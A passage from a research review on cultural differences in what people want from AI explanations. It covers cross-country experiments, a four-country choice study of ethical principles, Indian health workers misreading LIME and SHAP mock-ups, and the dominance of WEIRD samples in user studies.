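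This is evidence that cognitive style, a central idea in the cross-cultural research, is related to which AI explanations people prefer. But the comparison is between individuals, not countries. Earlier research found little sign that individual differences in thinking account for the differences between countries, so a preference among holistic thinkers in one sample does not show that people in China or Korea share it.

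The direction of the result is also surprising, because holistic thinkers should have preferred explanations that cite the robot's beliefs. They attend to the surroundings, and a robot's beliefs are often about its surroundings, such as the time of day or an empty fridge, while a goal concerns the robot itself.

Perhaps people see a machine's goal as a duty someone has assigned to it. In Peters and Carman's externalist examples, a system gives its task as the reason for its output, and that task could also count as a goal. If holistic thinkers understood the goals this way, their preference would fit Peters and Carman's prediction, but it would not if they understood the goals as something the agent itself wanted. Comparing beliefs with goals cannot show which understanding they had.

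The household-robot study by Kopecka and colleagues added explanations that combined a belief with a goal, and a baseline that restated the action. The researchers recruited 512 people in the UK and kept the answers of 468, after removing those who failed attention checks or gave the same answer throughout a set of questions. Each participant rated one explanation for each of 28 actions, judging how useful it was for understanding what the robot had done. There were seven explanations of each type, rated from 1 to 7, so the total for a type could range from 7 to 49.

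| Type of explanation | Median total | Average per explanation at that total |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and goal combined | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restatement of the action | 20 | 2.9 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between belief and goal explanations. For 64% of participants, the combined type came first or tied for first.

Cognitive style mattered much less than the type of explanation. Kopecka and colleagues measured whether people see causes in the interaction between an actor and the surroundings, and whether they attend to the whole scene or to details. Each extra point on the interaction measure was associated with a rating 0.64 points higher, out of a possible 49, for explanations that combined beliefs and goals. Neither measure was reliably related to the ratings of beliefs alone or goals alone, so the study did not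 clearly reproduce the preference for goals that holistic thinkers showed in the earlier study.

A second analysis does appear to show an effect, but nearly all of it comes from how people rated the restatements. Because some people rate every explanation highly, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's total for the restatements from that person's other totals. On these adjusted scores, people who attended more to the whole scene found belief explanations less useful, by 1.17 points for each point on the measure. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that such people more easily notice what a belief explanation leaves out. But these people's original ratings were only 0.09 points lower for belief explanations and about 1.09 points higher for restatements, and neither difference was statistically reliable.

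People who thought the robot was more rational gave higher ratings to belief, goal and combined explanations, but not reliably higher ratings to restatements. We would expect this if explanations that cite beliefs and goals suit people who already think of the machine as an agent. However, the relation was no longer statistically significant once Kopecka and colleagues subtracted the ratings of restatements, so the evidence is weak. If the relation is real, people in two countries could explain human behaviour in the same way but differ in how satisfied they are with the same explanation of a machine's decision, because people in one country more readily see software as rational.

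Another survey supports the preference for combined explanations. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence that explanations with only one factor were too short. Their participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included the agent's "valuings", or what it values. A bank giving this kind of explanation might add that it would rather refuse some customers who would have repaid than lend to many who would not. Some of the psychological research suggests that East Asians may want more detail than Westerners, but the UK participants also wanted more than a single reason.

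Most of these scenarios, such as a robot preparing a meal, differ from a refused loan because nobody loses anything. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which covered loan applications, found that users generally did not favour counterfactual explanations, except after a bad outcome such as a denied loan. A preference for goals over beliefs in a story about pancakes may therefore not hold when someone is refused a loan. The paper also found that users' preference for specific over abstract explanations was related to how deliberately they tended to think, which is a different aspect of cognitive style from whether they think analytically or holistically.

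Kopecka and colleagues describe their household-robot study as part of a wider cross-cultural project, but the study covers only the UK. They limited it to one country because nationality is known to affect both how people see causes and what they want from robots, and they warn against applying the results elsewhere. Kopecka and Such's 2025 study was also limited to the UK, and they proposed repeating it in other countries.

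None of these experiments gave internalist and externalist explanations of the same AI decision to people from different cultures. Peters and Carman wrote in 2024 that they knew of no such study and that the data to test their prediction were lacking. They also suggested that researchers could stop dividing users into individualists and collectivists and ask when people from different backgrounds are satisfied with one form of explanation, when they need the other, and whether the answer depends on what the system is for.

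## What have direct comparisons between countries found?

Few researchers have shown AI explanations to people in more than one country, and the two experiments closest to the question did not compare internalist with externalist explanations. One, in Germany and South Korea, varied the information that came with a chatbot's answers. The other asked people in four countries to choose between AI systems described as having different features, including decisions "explained in simple terms". Both found differences between countries, but mostly in people's general attitudes to AI systems.

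### Different ratings or different preferences?

Suppose the bank sends the same feature attribution to applicants in two countries and gets average satisfaction scores of 4.3 and 3.1. It can't tell from this gap whether to write a different letter for the second country. To find out, it has to test at least two letters in both countries. The invented scores below show two possible results if it also tries a letter that cites its 60-point rule.

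| Letter | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Rule, first possible result | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Rule, second possible result | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

If the rule scores 4.0 in Country A and 2.8 in Country B, people in both countries prefer the feature attribution by 0.3 points, and people in Country B give both explanations lower scores. If the rule instead scores 3.6 in Country B, people there prefer it by 0.5 points, while people in Country A still prefer the feature attribution by 0.3. Statisticians call this difference in preferences an interaction between country and explanation, and here its size is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8 points. The bank has a reason to send different letters in the two countries only if there is an interaction.

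A difference in average ratings between countries doesn't necessarily mean that each country needs its own design. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study on another subject, tested how companion-like behaviour by chatbots affected people's ratings of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria. Indian and Nigerian participants trusted chatbots more than American and British participants did, even after the analysis allowed for other characteristics. Yet the behaviour had similar effects in the four-country sample and in an earlier American one.

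### A chatbot in Germany and South Korea

In *The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception*, Said, Kang and Potinteu compared how 297 people in Germany and South Korea perceived a chatbot called ExplainitAI, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They used quota-based samples, in which recruiters fill a set number of places for each group of people. They varied the topic of the chatbot's answers and one aspect of explanation, called "contextual information".

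The Korean participants trusted the AI more than the Germans did, had better experiences with it and were more inclined to see it as an opportunity. Participants trusted it less on disputed social topics, such as migration, than on health or entertainment. These are differences in level, like the 1.2-point gap in the bank's scores. The two countries may differ because Koreans had used such systems more, or because the questions meant something slightly different in Korean and German. To rule out the second explanation, researchers have to establish measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in both groups.

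Said and colleagues also report interactions between country, topic and explanation. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to showing that the same explanation can work differently in two countries. But their conference summary doesn't give the size or direction of the interactions. Koreans might have responded better than Germans to contextual information, as the research on holistic thinking would suggest, or worse, or differently on only one topic. A sample of 297 is also small for a pattern that depends on three factors.

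Even a clear result would be hard to apply to a refused loan, because a chatbot's answer about migration is not a decision about the reader. The reported outcomes were trust, experience and attitudes to AI, not satisfaction with the explanation. If the topic changes how people in each country respond to an explanation, results for entertainment may not hold for health, let alone credit.

Peters and Carman list a related, older study that compared East Asia and the West on direct and indirect recommendations from robots. Whether a robot should say "take the left-hand path" or hint at it is as much about politeness as about explanation.

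Larger experiments are feasible. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), researchers surveyed 1,100 people in nine languages across ten countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. They varied how humanlike a chatbot was. A similar experiment could vary the explanation instead.

### Choosing between AI systems in four countries

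Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, studied what people want from AI systems by asking them to choose between systems rather than give ratings. The 829 participants lived in the United States (246), Germany (228), China (205) and Australia (150). Each participant imagined one of three situations: receiving a diagnosis and treatment with the help of AI, having an AI system assess a bank loan application, or taking a course taught by AI. They then made 11 choices, each between two systems.

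Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness, transparency and responsibility. A short promise explained each principle. People had to give up some principles to get others, so their choices show more about their priorities than answers to a survey in which they can call everything important.

Carroll and colleagues analysed the choices with a multinomial logit model, a standard tool in economics and marketing. The model gives each principle a weight, β, and adds up the weights of the principles a system offers to get its value, V:

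V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₁x₁₁

Here x is 1 if the system offers a principle and 0 if it does not. (The full model also has a constant, which makes no difference to the examples below, and a term for influences it cannot observe.) The probability that someone chooses system A over system B depends on the difference between their values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Every system in the experiment had exactly four principles, and the model sets the weight of solidarity, the least popular principle, at zero. Suppose two systems share three principles, but the fourth is transparency in system A and solidarity in system B. If people valued the two systems equally, each would have a 50% chance of being chosen. The published weight for transparency in China is 0.126, which raises A's chance to 1 / (1 + e^−0.126), or about 53%. In Australia the weight is 0.216 and the chance is about 55%. The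 United States and Germany fall in between.

The printed Chinese weights appear to contain a small arithmetical error. For all 11 principles, they match the result of applying China's difference from the average to the German weight instead of to the average. The German and Australian figures both imply an average transparency weight of 0.163 across the countries. China was 0.061 below that, which would make its weight 0.102 and the probability 52.5%. With this correction, transparency still has a small effect in China.

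Neither the Chinese nor the Australian weight for transparency differed significantly from the average. Carroll and colleagues compared each country with the average rather than with the other countries, so this does not prove that the two agree. They differed much more clearly on privacy, whose weight was 0.076 in China, significantly below average, and 0.372 in Australia, significantly above. Adding privacy to one of two otherwise equal systems would raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 52% in China and 59% in Australia.

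Transparency ranked second among the principles in China, just behind fairness, and would narrowly rank first with the corrected weights. In Australia it ranked third, well behind privacy and safety. If one system offered transparency and an otherwise identical one offered privacy, the published weights would give the transparent system a 51% chance of being chosen in China and a 46% chance in Australia. So the Chinese participants gave transparency less weight than the Australians did, but more weight relative to the other principles.

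That pattern could arise without any difference in values. In a logit model, people who choose less consistently have smaller weights for everything, because their choices are harder to predict. Nine of the 11 Chinese weights were below average, and the other two belonged to principles that hardly anyone cared about. Carroll and colleagues found a significant difference between the countries, but their test could not establish whether it came from people's preferences or from how consistently they chose.

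### Four kinds of respondent

Carroll and colleagues also sorted people by the choices they made, ignoring nationality. They used latent class analysis, which looks for groups whose members seem to share the same weights, and found four groups. The probabilities in this table again refer to two systems that are equal except that one offers transparency.

| Class | Share of participants | Weight of transparency | Chance of choosing the transparent system | Principle with the largest weight |
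|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 0.41 | 60% | Privacy (1.57) |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.42 | 60% | Fairness (0.59) |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 50% | Responsibility (0.10) |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.30 | 57% | Avoiding harm (2.08) |

Almost half the participants were therefore indifferent to transparency, and most of the others wanted it about equally. The weights range from 0.01 to 0.42 across classes but only from 0.126 to 0.216 across countries. The comparison is biased towards larger differences between classes, because the software formed the classes from the same choices that are being compared, whereas nobody chose the countries to maximise the contrast.

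Even so, the classes predicted people's choices better. The Bayesian information criterion measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for every extra weight, and a lower score is better. The simplest model scored 12,403. Allowing the weights to vary by country and situation raised the score to 12,660, while sorting people into classes lowered it to 12,148. On a different test without this penalty, country and situation did significantly improve the fit.

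Nationality still affected which class people fell into. The published estimates, adjusted for situation, age and other characteristics, imply that about 64% of the Chinese participants and 35% of the Australians were "ethically disengaged". A national average can therefore hide differences within a country. A bank's letter to "the Chinese customer" would reach a majority with little interest in transparency and a large minority who want it.

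Carroll and colleagues suggest that the disengaged participants may trust institutions to keep AI under control, since responsibility was the only principle to which they gave a significant weight. But the effect is slight. Offering responsibility would raise the chance that they choose a system from 50% to 52.5%. Some of them may also have been bored rather than trusting, because people who click more or less at random would end up with weights near zero too, and the study's attention check came before the 11 choices.

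### What else differed between the samples

The participants in the United States, Germany and Australia came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, while those in China came from another platform, Credamo. The design therefore cannot separate differences between China and the West from differences in who signs up to each platform or how they tend to answer surveys.

The age difference between the samples is less of a worry. The Americans averaged 42.0 years and the Chinese participants 32.5, and two thirds of the Chinese sample were under 35, compared with less than a third of the American sample. But the Germans, who averaged 33.8, still gave privacy three times as much weight as the Chinese participants did. Age also did not predict which class a person belonged to.

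Translation may have affected the results for at least one principle. Carroll and colleagues had the text translated into Chinese and German and then back into English to check it. The English heading "non-maleficence" became "no harm" in German, but the Chinese heading, 无恶意, means something closer to "no malice", and a system can injure people without malice. The Chinese participants fell furthest below the average on this principle. The promises under the heading were about safety in all three languages, so the heading is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

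The wording of "transparency" limits what the study can show about explanations in any of the four countries. The term combined three promises, that the system was transparent in how it functions, that it explained decisions in simple terms, and that its source code and use of data were public. Someone who chose it might want journalists to be able to inspect the code but have no interest in an explanation of her own case. The study included the possibility of appealing against a decision under fairness instead.

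Participants in the experiment also did not read any explanations, so their views on transparency don't show which kind of explanation they would prefer. For example, applicants in Shanghai and Sydney could value simple explanations equally but disagree about whether a good one lists points or refers to the bank's rules.

### Variation within a country

The situation participants imagined changed their priorities about as much as their nationality did. Those who imagined an AI-taught course gave transparency 0.057 less weight than average, almost the same as the Chinese difference of 0.061, although only the course's effect was statistically significant. Those who imagined a loan application gave fairness 0.114 more weight than average, which made it their most important principle.

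People within one country also prefer different kinds of explanation in different situations. Ahn and colleagues (2025) gave 698 people in the United States six kinds of explanation in six scenarios. Some were contrastive, meaning that they explained an outcome by comparing it with another. Overall, participants liked a complete explanation best. But when an AI-based screening process had denied a man a loan, they preferred a counterfactual or a comparison with other people.

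*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* also found that counterfactuals became popular only after bad news. If researchers tested American reactions to Peter's loan and Korean reactions to a film recommendation, they might conclude that Americans like counterfactuals and Koreans do not, when the only difference was that Peter had lost something. They could make the same mistake less obviously even with identical letters, if a refused loan is a disaster in one country and an inconvenience in the other.

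The choice of explanation can have large effects too. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants worked through simulated loan approvals and then rated their trust in the system. The average rating was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with contextual ones and 4.22 with ones that people could question. The 1.24-point difference between the lowest and highest averages is about as large as the invented gap between the bank's two countries. Novices responded most to having an explanation at all, so an explanation may seem to work better in one country only because its sample contains more novices.

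Differences in personality can reverse an explanation's effect. Kopecka and colleagues cite research on "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. In that research, explanations of recommendations made people with a low need for cognition more confident, but could make people with a high need less confident. An average for a whole country would combine the two reactions and might show no effect.

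How much explanation people want also depends on what they expected to happen. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment in which 227 single people in the United States used a dating site the researchers had invented. The site told them it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. It then presented two, five or ten, and participants could ask for more information about the result before rating their trust in the system.

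People who got the promised five trusted the system without an explanation. When the site found ten, a simple explanation increased trust, even though the surprise was pleasant. When it found only two, people needed a more detailed explanation. According to Penn State, lead author Yuan Sun said that people whose expectations are unmet may think "something is wrong with them".

Expectations of banks also differ between countries. In a country where banks refuse most applications for a €10,000 loan, an applicant may see a refusal as normal and want only a line or two of explanation. The same applicant might want a full explanation in a country where banks seldom refuse anyone with a steady income. A comparison of the two countries would find a difference in how much explanation people want, but the cause would be lending practices rather than a cultural habit of explaining things by traits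 or circumstances. Researchers could check for this by asking participants what decision they expect before showing it to them.

Another of the dating-site researchers, Joseph Walther, points out that asking a person why they did something surprising can be intrusive and awkward, whereas people seem "unafraid to ask the intelligent machine". In the Pacific societies where people are expected not to speculate aloud about what others are thinking, someone who wouldn't ask about a neighbour's motives may therefore still ask about a credit score. Walther's participants were all in the United States, so this is only a possibility for now.

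Some psychologists have found that East Asians want more detail than Westerners. Two experiments in Japan are relevant because they tested whether longer explanations persuade people more. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) asked people to choose a route with the help of an AI recommendation. In the first experiment, participants who received an explanation trusted the AI more and accepted its advice more often than those who received none. Trust and acceptance did not differ significantly between explanations of 100 and 300 Japanese characters.

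In the second experiment, Maehigashi and Yamada added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. Participants accepted the advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000. Length did not affect trust. A hundred Japanese characters correspond to about 50 English words, so acceptance stopped rising once an explanation reached the length of a short paragraph.

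The study had no Western group, so the Japanese participants may still have wanted more detail than Americans would. A long text can also repeat a single cause, while the studies of detail were partly about how many causes people consider relevant. And someone refused a loan has more reason to read a whole explanation than someone choosing a route. Even so, a bank that tripled the length of its letters to Japanese customers because of research on East Asian thinking would have little reason to expect customers to accept them more readily.

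## What do users in poorer and rural settings ask of an explanation?

People who take part in online experiments usually read easily and know how to fill in a survey. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 35 women who were community health workers in rural India, none of whom used a computer. These workers are village women with a few weeks of medical training who go door to door giving advice and basic care. The interviewees wanted an AI system to explain its diagnoses, although hardly any of them understood the explanations they saw.

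Few researchers have studied what users in poorer and rural settings want from an explanation. *Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (Okolo, Dell and Vashistha, 2022) reviews research on explainable AI (XAI) in Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. It covers 16 papers, all from 2019 to 2021, while a Google Scholar search for XAI in general gave about 18,000 results for the same period. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 18,000 results were unfiltered and the 16 papers were selected from 208 search results in English. Still, only three of the 16 papers involved the system's intended users. All three were about India, and one was about fashion retail.

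### A mock-up that diagnosed jaundice

Jaundice turns a newborn's skin yellow, and the yellow spreads from the head towards the hands and feet as it gets worse. Okolo and colleagues gave each worker an iPad and a life-size doll that they had coloured yellow. When the worker photographed the doll, an app on the iPad displayed a level of jaundice with two explanations. The team had chosen every result in advance, so the app used no AI.

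The explanations imitated LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods, which for a photograph show how much each area of the image contributed to the result. The LIME version coloured the important parts of the body yellow and the rest grey. The SHAP version repeated the photograph three times, for mild, moderate and severe jaundice, with yellow squares on the areas that counted towards each level and green squares on those that counted against it. The standard versions use red, but the team avoided it because staff at a local health organisation warned that the workers would take it to mean danger. The team also translated the text into Hindi.

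All the workers struggled, and only one of the 35 could use the colour scale beside the images. The last column of this table is an inference from what the workers said, because the interviews did not test causes.

| On the screen | Intended meaning | How some workers read it | Likely source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow areas | These counted most towards the result | These parts of the baby have jaundice | Medical knowledge and the choice of yellow |
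| A grey face | The face counted little | The baby has darker skin | The choice of grey |
| Three copies of the photograph | The evidence for each level of jaundice | One baby getting better or worse | The layout |
| Copies of different sizes | More or less confidence | Children of different ages | The layout |
| "95% confidence" | The system is fairly sure | A body temperature of 95°F | Work with thermometers |
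| −0.000010 | A tiny contribution against the result | 10 | Little practice with decimals |

The most common mistake was to think the app's yellow highlighting marked symptoms, when it marked the areas that led the model to its prediction. The two are easy to confuse because yellow feet are both a sign of severe jaundice and a reason for a model to predict it, and the highlighting was also yellow. If the model had reacted to a yellow blanket, a worker who understood the highlighting could have noticed the error, while one looking for symptoms might only have been puzzled.

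The workers also had firm ideas about colour, learned from public health materials. Green meant safe, yellow meant a warning, red meant danger, and grey or blue meant a lack of blood. This code is cultural in a broad sense, but it has nothing to do with individualism or collectivism. When the team replaced the colours with shapes and short descriptions, a few workers came closer to the intended meaning, some of them with help, but most still saw symptoms.

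Lack of schooling explains only part of the difficulty. Of the 35 women, 22 had at least finished high school, yet almost none could interpret the mathematical notation. People elsewhere would struggle with many explanations too. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers wrote explanations for the users of a medical AI system. The researchers judged that users would need to know machine learning to understand 88% of the developers' solutions.

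Training seems to help people understand explanations a great deal. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh assessed explanations from a system that estimates risks to mothers' health. They preferred a combination of rules and SHAP in 71.4% of their responses. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that written explanations alongside SHAP charts helped laypeople most, while experts could already read the charts. Familiarity with this kind of display therefore probably matters more here than a collectivist outlook. To test this, researchers would have to show the same explanations to health workers with similar schooling in a WEIRD country.

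Interviews are good at uncovering misreadings that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire, such as reading confidence as a temperature. They can't establish how common a misreading is among India's million or so community health workers, especially since Okolo and colleagues kept changing the screens between interviews. The team also could not tell whether the problem lay in their drawings, in LIME and SHAP, or in the complexity of diagnosing jaundice.

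### Why the workers still wanted explanations

The workers wanted the app to show which symptoms had affected its prediction. This seems to fit Peters and Carman's expectation that people in collectivist cultures prefer externalist explanations, because a baby's symptoms are outside the software. But doctors in Western countries also explain diagnoses by citing symptoms, so the preference may come from medicine rather than from Indian culture.

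The workers were less interested in how the app reached its result. Several thought of it as another device like their thermometers and blood pressure monitors, which show a reading without explaining how they got it, and one said that a machine can never be wrong.

The workers saw explanations mainly as a way to learn and to win families' trust. Because they had so little medical training, many hoped the app would teach them to recognise jaundice themselves. Two said that patients already trusted them more when they brought picture cards, and others expected an explanation to convince parents that the app had not reached its decision at random. But one worker warned that too much explanation might make villagers panic.

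Some of this enthusiasm may have been politeness. The interviewers came from an American university and asked the workers whether explanations would be helpful, while a member of the local organisation's staff sat in the room. But at least one worker found both explanations very confusing and told the team to remove them unless it could make them understandable.

More worryingly, the explanations reinforced workers' trust in the app without increasing their understanding. Most already trusted its prediction, and when an explanation conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they tended to doubt themselves instead of the app.

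### Between the clinic and the family

*It cannot do all of my work*, an earlier study by Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), suggests that workers may not foresee this effect. The researchers telephoned 21 health workers in the same state after sending them a short video in which a health worker scans a baby with her phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia without giving reasons. The video mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes, but 17 of the 21 said they would trust it, and six would believe it over their own diagnosis. Fifteen were confident they would know when it was wrong. The women who later used the jaundice mock-up were much less sure of themselves, so people's predictions about an imaginary app may be a poor guide to how they would use a real one.

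Nineteen of the 21 workers expected families to believe the worker over the app if the two disagreed. One said that parents appreciate having someone in front of them who touches the child and talks things through. If she is right, families will hear the worker's own explanation, so the app has to give her something she can repeat. The study did not include any families, so this is only the workers' view.

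Workers also have a reputation to protect. Three said that if the app malfunctioned or contradicted them, they would not tell patients. One planned to say she suddenly felt ill and would come back later. The family would then get no explanation of the disagreement, even if the app had shown the worker a good one.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, observed how twenty health workers in rural Rajasthan explained family planning. Each worker received a phone call from someone playing a woman who wanted advice. When the caller raised a social or material concern, the workers often responded with information about health risks, denied that there was a problem or promised unspecified help.

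Sehgal and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 146 health workers in Bihar that found a similar mismatch. The workers often mentioned family pressure and household norms when asked why a woman might reject their advice, but mostly talked about the benefits to her health when asked what they would say to her. So people who explain behaviour by external causes don't necessarily use external reasons to persuade someone. The workers' training, which concentrates on medical content, may be responsible.

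An AI system can add to the pressure on a family. When Sehgal and colleagues let health workers try a chatbot for practising difficult conversations, several suggested playing its voice to relatives. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot, tested with 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives, that came to influence patients' decisions as well as those of staff. Indian health workers receive a payment for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up, so a recorded explanation that persuades a hesitant woman may benefit the worker more than the woman. Sehgal and colleagues consider an informed refusal a legitimate result of a conversation.

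The tone of a chatbot's advice affects how much health workers rely on it. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Indian health workers checked advice more carefully when it appealed to authority, but tended to over-rely on it in ambiguous cases when it took the form of a story. The least experienced workers followed 97.4% of the advice from a chatbot that presented itself as a friend, although the differences between groups of workers were not statistically significant.

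### Local languages and voices

Translation can change what people think a system does. The closest Hindi word to the jaundice app's "predicted" is *bhavishyavaanee*, which also means "prophecy". One worker therefore concluded that the app's answer was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis. The translation happened to give her a more accurate view of the app than colleagues who thought it was infallible.

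For people who read with difficulty, hearing an explanation may matter more than which reasons it gives. In *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), 34 people with limited literacy looked at a financial app's app-store page and rated how confident they felt about installing it. They then heard a simple Urdu summary of the app's policies, written by a language model. Before the summary, 73% of the women and 88% of the men were confident. Afterwards, 42% of the women and 86% of the men were cautious. Everyone heard the summary second, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. Even so, an explanation that people could follow made them warier. The jaundice explanations had the opposite effect, increasing trust among people who could not follow them.

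Studies of farming advice also suggest that language and access matter. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) tested a WhatsApp chatbot that turned soil sensor readings into advice in the local language. Farmers found it easier to use than dashboard charts, whatever their literacy. They trusted it because it was precise about their own land and because it often confirmed what they already thought. The second reason is a poor basis for deciding when to rely on the chatbot, since wrong advice can also match a farmer's intuition.

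In Ghana, the 36 smallholders surveyed for *Pezego-HITL* (2026) asked for voice and for Twi, a widely spoken local language. They strongly agreed that they trusted the AI's advice more when they knew an agricultural officer had checked it. This effect is self-reported, which makes it weaker evidence than a comparison of their responses to checked and unchecked advice.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that patients in sub-Saharan Africa should receive a plain account, in their own language, of what a diagnostic system found and why. Patients have not yet confirmed that such an account would satisfy them. Asking them would also require many translations. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), which surveyed Africans in English about trust, notes that the continent has at least 75 languages with over a million speakers each.

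### The people who build the systems

Developers may decide that users won't benefit from explanations before any user has seen one. For *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 people who build AI systems for social projects in countries such as Uganda, Nigeria, India and Brazil. All 12 thought explainable AI would help them in their own work, such as finding a model's errors, but only three used it. The others lacked the expertise or convenient tools, or had more urgent priorities. Some of the 12 doubted that explanations would help users who had little experience with digital technology. Two of those who described this difficulty were talking about policymakers and bankers, so it is not limited to rural users.

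The interviews covered only English speakers, ten of them in universities, but several of the developers drew a useful distinction between direct users, who operate a system, and indirect users, who live with its decisions. In one farming project, the direct users were banks and the indirect users were farmers. Developers met direct users regularly but found it hard to involve indirect users. One developer, who worked on distributing aid, wanted people to feel comfortable with the algorithm and have a general idea of how it worked, but did not expect them to understand individual decisions, though a family refused aid would probably want to know why.

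The woman who was refused €10,000 is an indirect user too, and in many countries her file would look very different. In *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) report that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers. Lenders there have explored scoring people by their mobile payments and purchases of phone credit. A feature attribution could show a trader in Nairobi that she had lost points for topping up her phone irregularly. She might understand this and still not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. She may also have more pressing questions, because critics accuse some Kenyan lenders of charging over 100% a year and publicly shaming people who fall behind. The paper is mainly about how lenders build their scores and doesn't establish what reasons borrowers would accept.

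## Whose judgments have shaped the explanations that AI systems give?

Before someone reads an explanation of a machine decision, other people have often judged similar explanations. Participants in user studies help researchers decide which kinds of explanation work. Annotators, whom developers pay to rate or compare AI outputs, influence how language models phrase their answers. Researchers know a fair amount about where the participants live but much less about where the annotators live.

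### Participants in user studies

In July 2022 Peters and Carman searched three databases for papers that had asked people about explanations of AI decisions. The search went back to 2012 and returned 2,523 results. They removed duplicates and papers that did not fit, added 14 found by following citations, and ended up with 206. Each then classified every paper separately. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

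| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| The participants' country or region | 107 papers gave it and 99 (48.1%) did not |
| The kind of society sampled, in those 107 papers | 87 (81.3%) sampled only WEIRD societies, 9 only non-WEIRD ones and 11 both |
| Any sign of awareness that cultural differences might limit the results | 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%) showed none |
| Conclusions about people beyond those studied, in the 107 papers | 75 (70.1%) drew them |

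The United States appeared in 53 of the 107 papers, the United Kingdom in 13 and Germany in 12. One reason is that 60 of the 206 papers used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to recruit participants. According to research that Peters and Carman cite, 80% of its workers are American.

The share of the 206 papers that sampled only WEIRD societies could be anywhere from 42% to 90%, depending on the 99 papers that name no country. The true share is probably closer to 90% than to 42%. Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021), in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, found that researchers in a neighbouring field rarely state the country when readers can assume it is the United States. But Peters and Carman excluded papers not written in English, so they would have missed any user studies published only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

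Sampling one country does no harm if the conclusions are limited to it, and 24 of the 87 papers with only WEIRD participants limited theirs in this way. The others contained at least one sentence about people in general. One pilot study reported that "users" care more about how to solve an error than about why it happened. Peters and Carman counted a paper as generalising if it contained a single sentence like this. That is a strict rule, since many readers would take "users" as shorthand for the people in the study. Peters and Carman reply that authors revise a paper many times before publication and could have added a qualification. Five of the nine papers with only non-WEIRD participants generalised too.

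Peters and Carman read 34 reviews of explainable AI user studies and found that 28 did not mention that responses to explanations might vary with culture or social context. Only two mentioned a cultural difference that matters for explanations, such as a preference for simple or complex ones. One review included a warning against overgeneralising, but Peters and Carman found a sentence in the same review that overgeneralised.

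### Is explainable AI unusual?

Research on how people use computers has a similar imbalance. Linxen and colleagues examined papers from 2016 to 2020 from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 2,768 papers with human participants, 1,076 included the participants' countries or enough information to infer them. These papers described 1,507 groups of participants, 73% of which were Western.

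Peters and Carman suggest that the problem may be worse in explainable AI, where they put the figure at 81%. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since Linxen and colleagues counted groups of participants and Peters and Carman counted papers. Linxen and colleagues would count a paper comparing Americans with Indians as one Western and one non-Western group, while Peters and Carman would count it once, under "both".

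Linxen and colleagues also compared each country's share of participants with its share of the world's population. Americans made up 54.8% of the participants whose country was known and 4.25% of the world's people, so they were overrepresented by a factor of about 13. The team then made the same comparison for groups of participants instead of individuals. India and China each had a little over a fifth of the groups they would have had in proportion to their populations, and 102 of the world's 195 countries had none.

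The participants were also unusually well educated. Only 24% of the papers described schooling in enough detail to compare, but in those papers about 70% of participants were attending or had attended university, and 0.05% had no formal education. People like the Indian health workers who read "95% confidence" as a temperature would seldom appear in such a study, even one done in India.

The imbalance at CHI shrank. The share of non-Western groups rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020, while the American share fell from 44% in 2018 to 25% in 2020. Linxen and colleagues think that online studies, efforts to widen the field and the conference's move to Glasgow in 2019 may have helped. In 81% of the papers, at least one author worked in the country where the participants lived. If that holds for explainable AI too, the range of participants will widen mainly when researchers in more countries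 take up the subject.

Papers at FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithms, have also focused mostly on Western populations. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024), an analysis of social computing research, cites a count in which 84% of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 had this focus.

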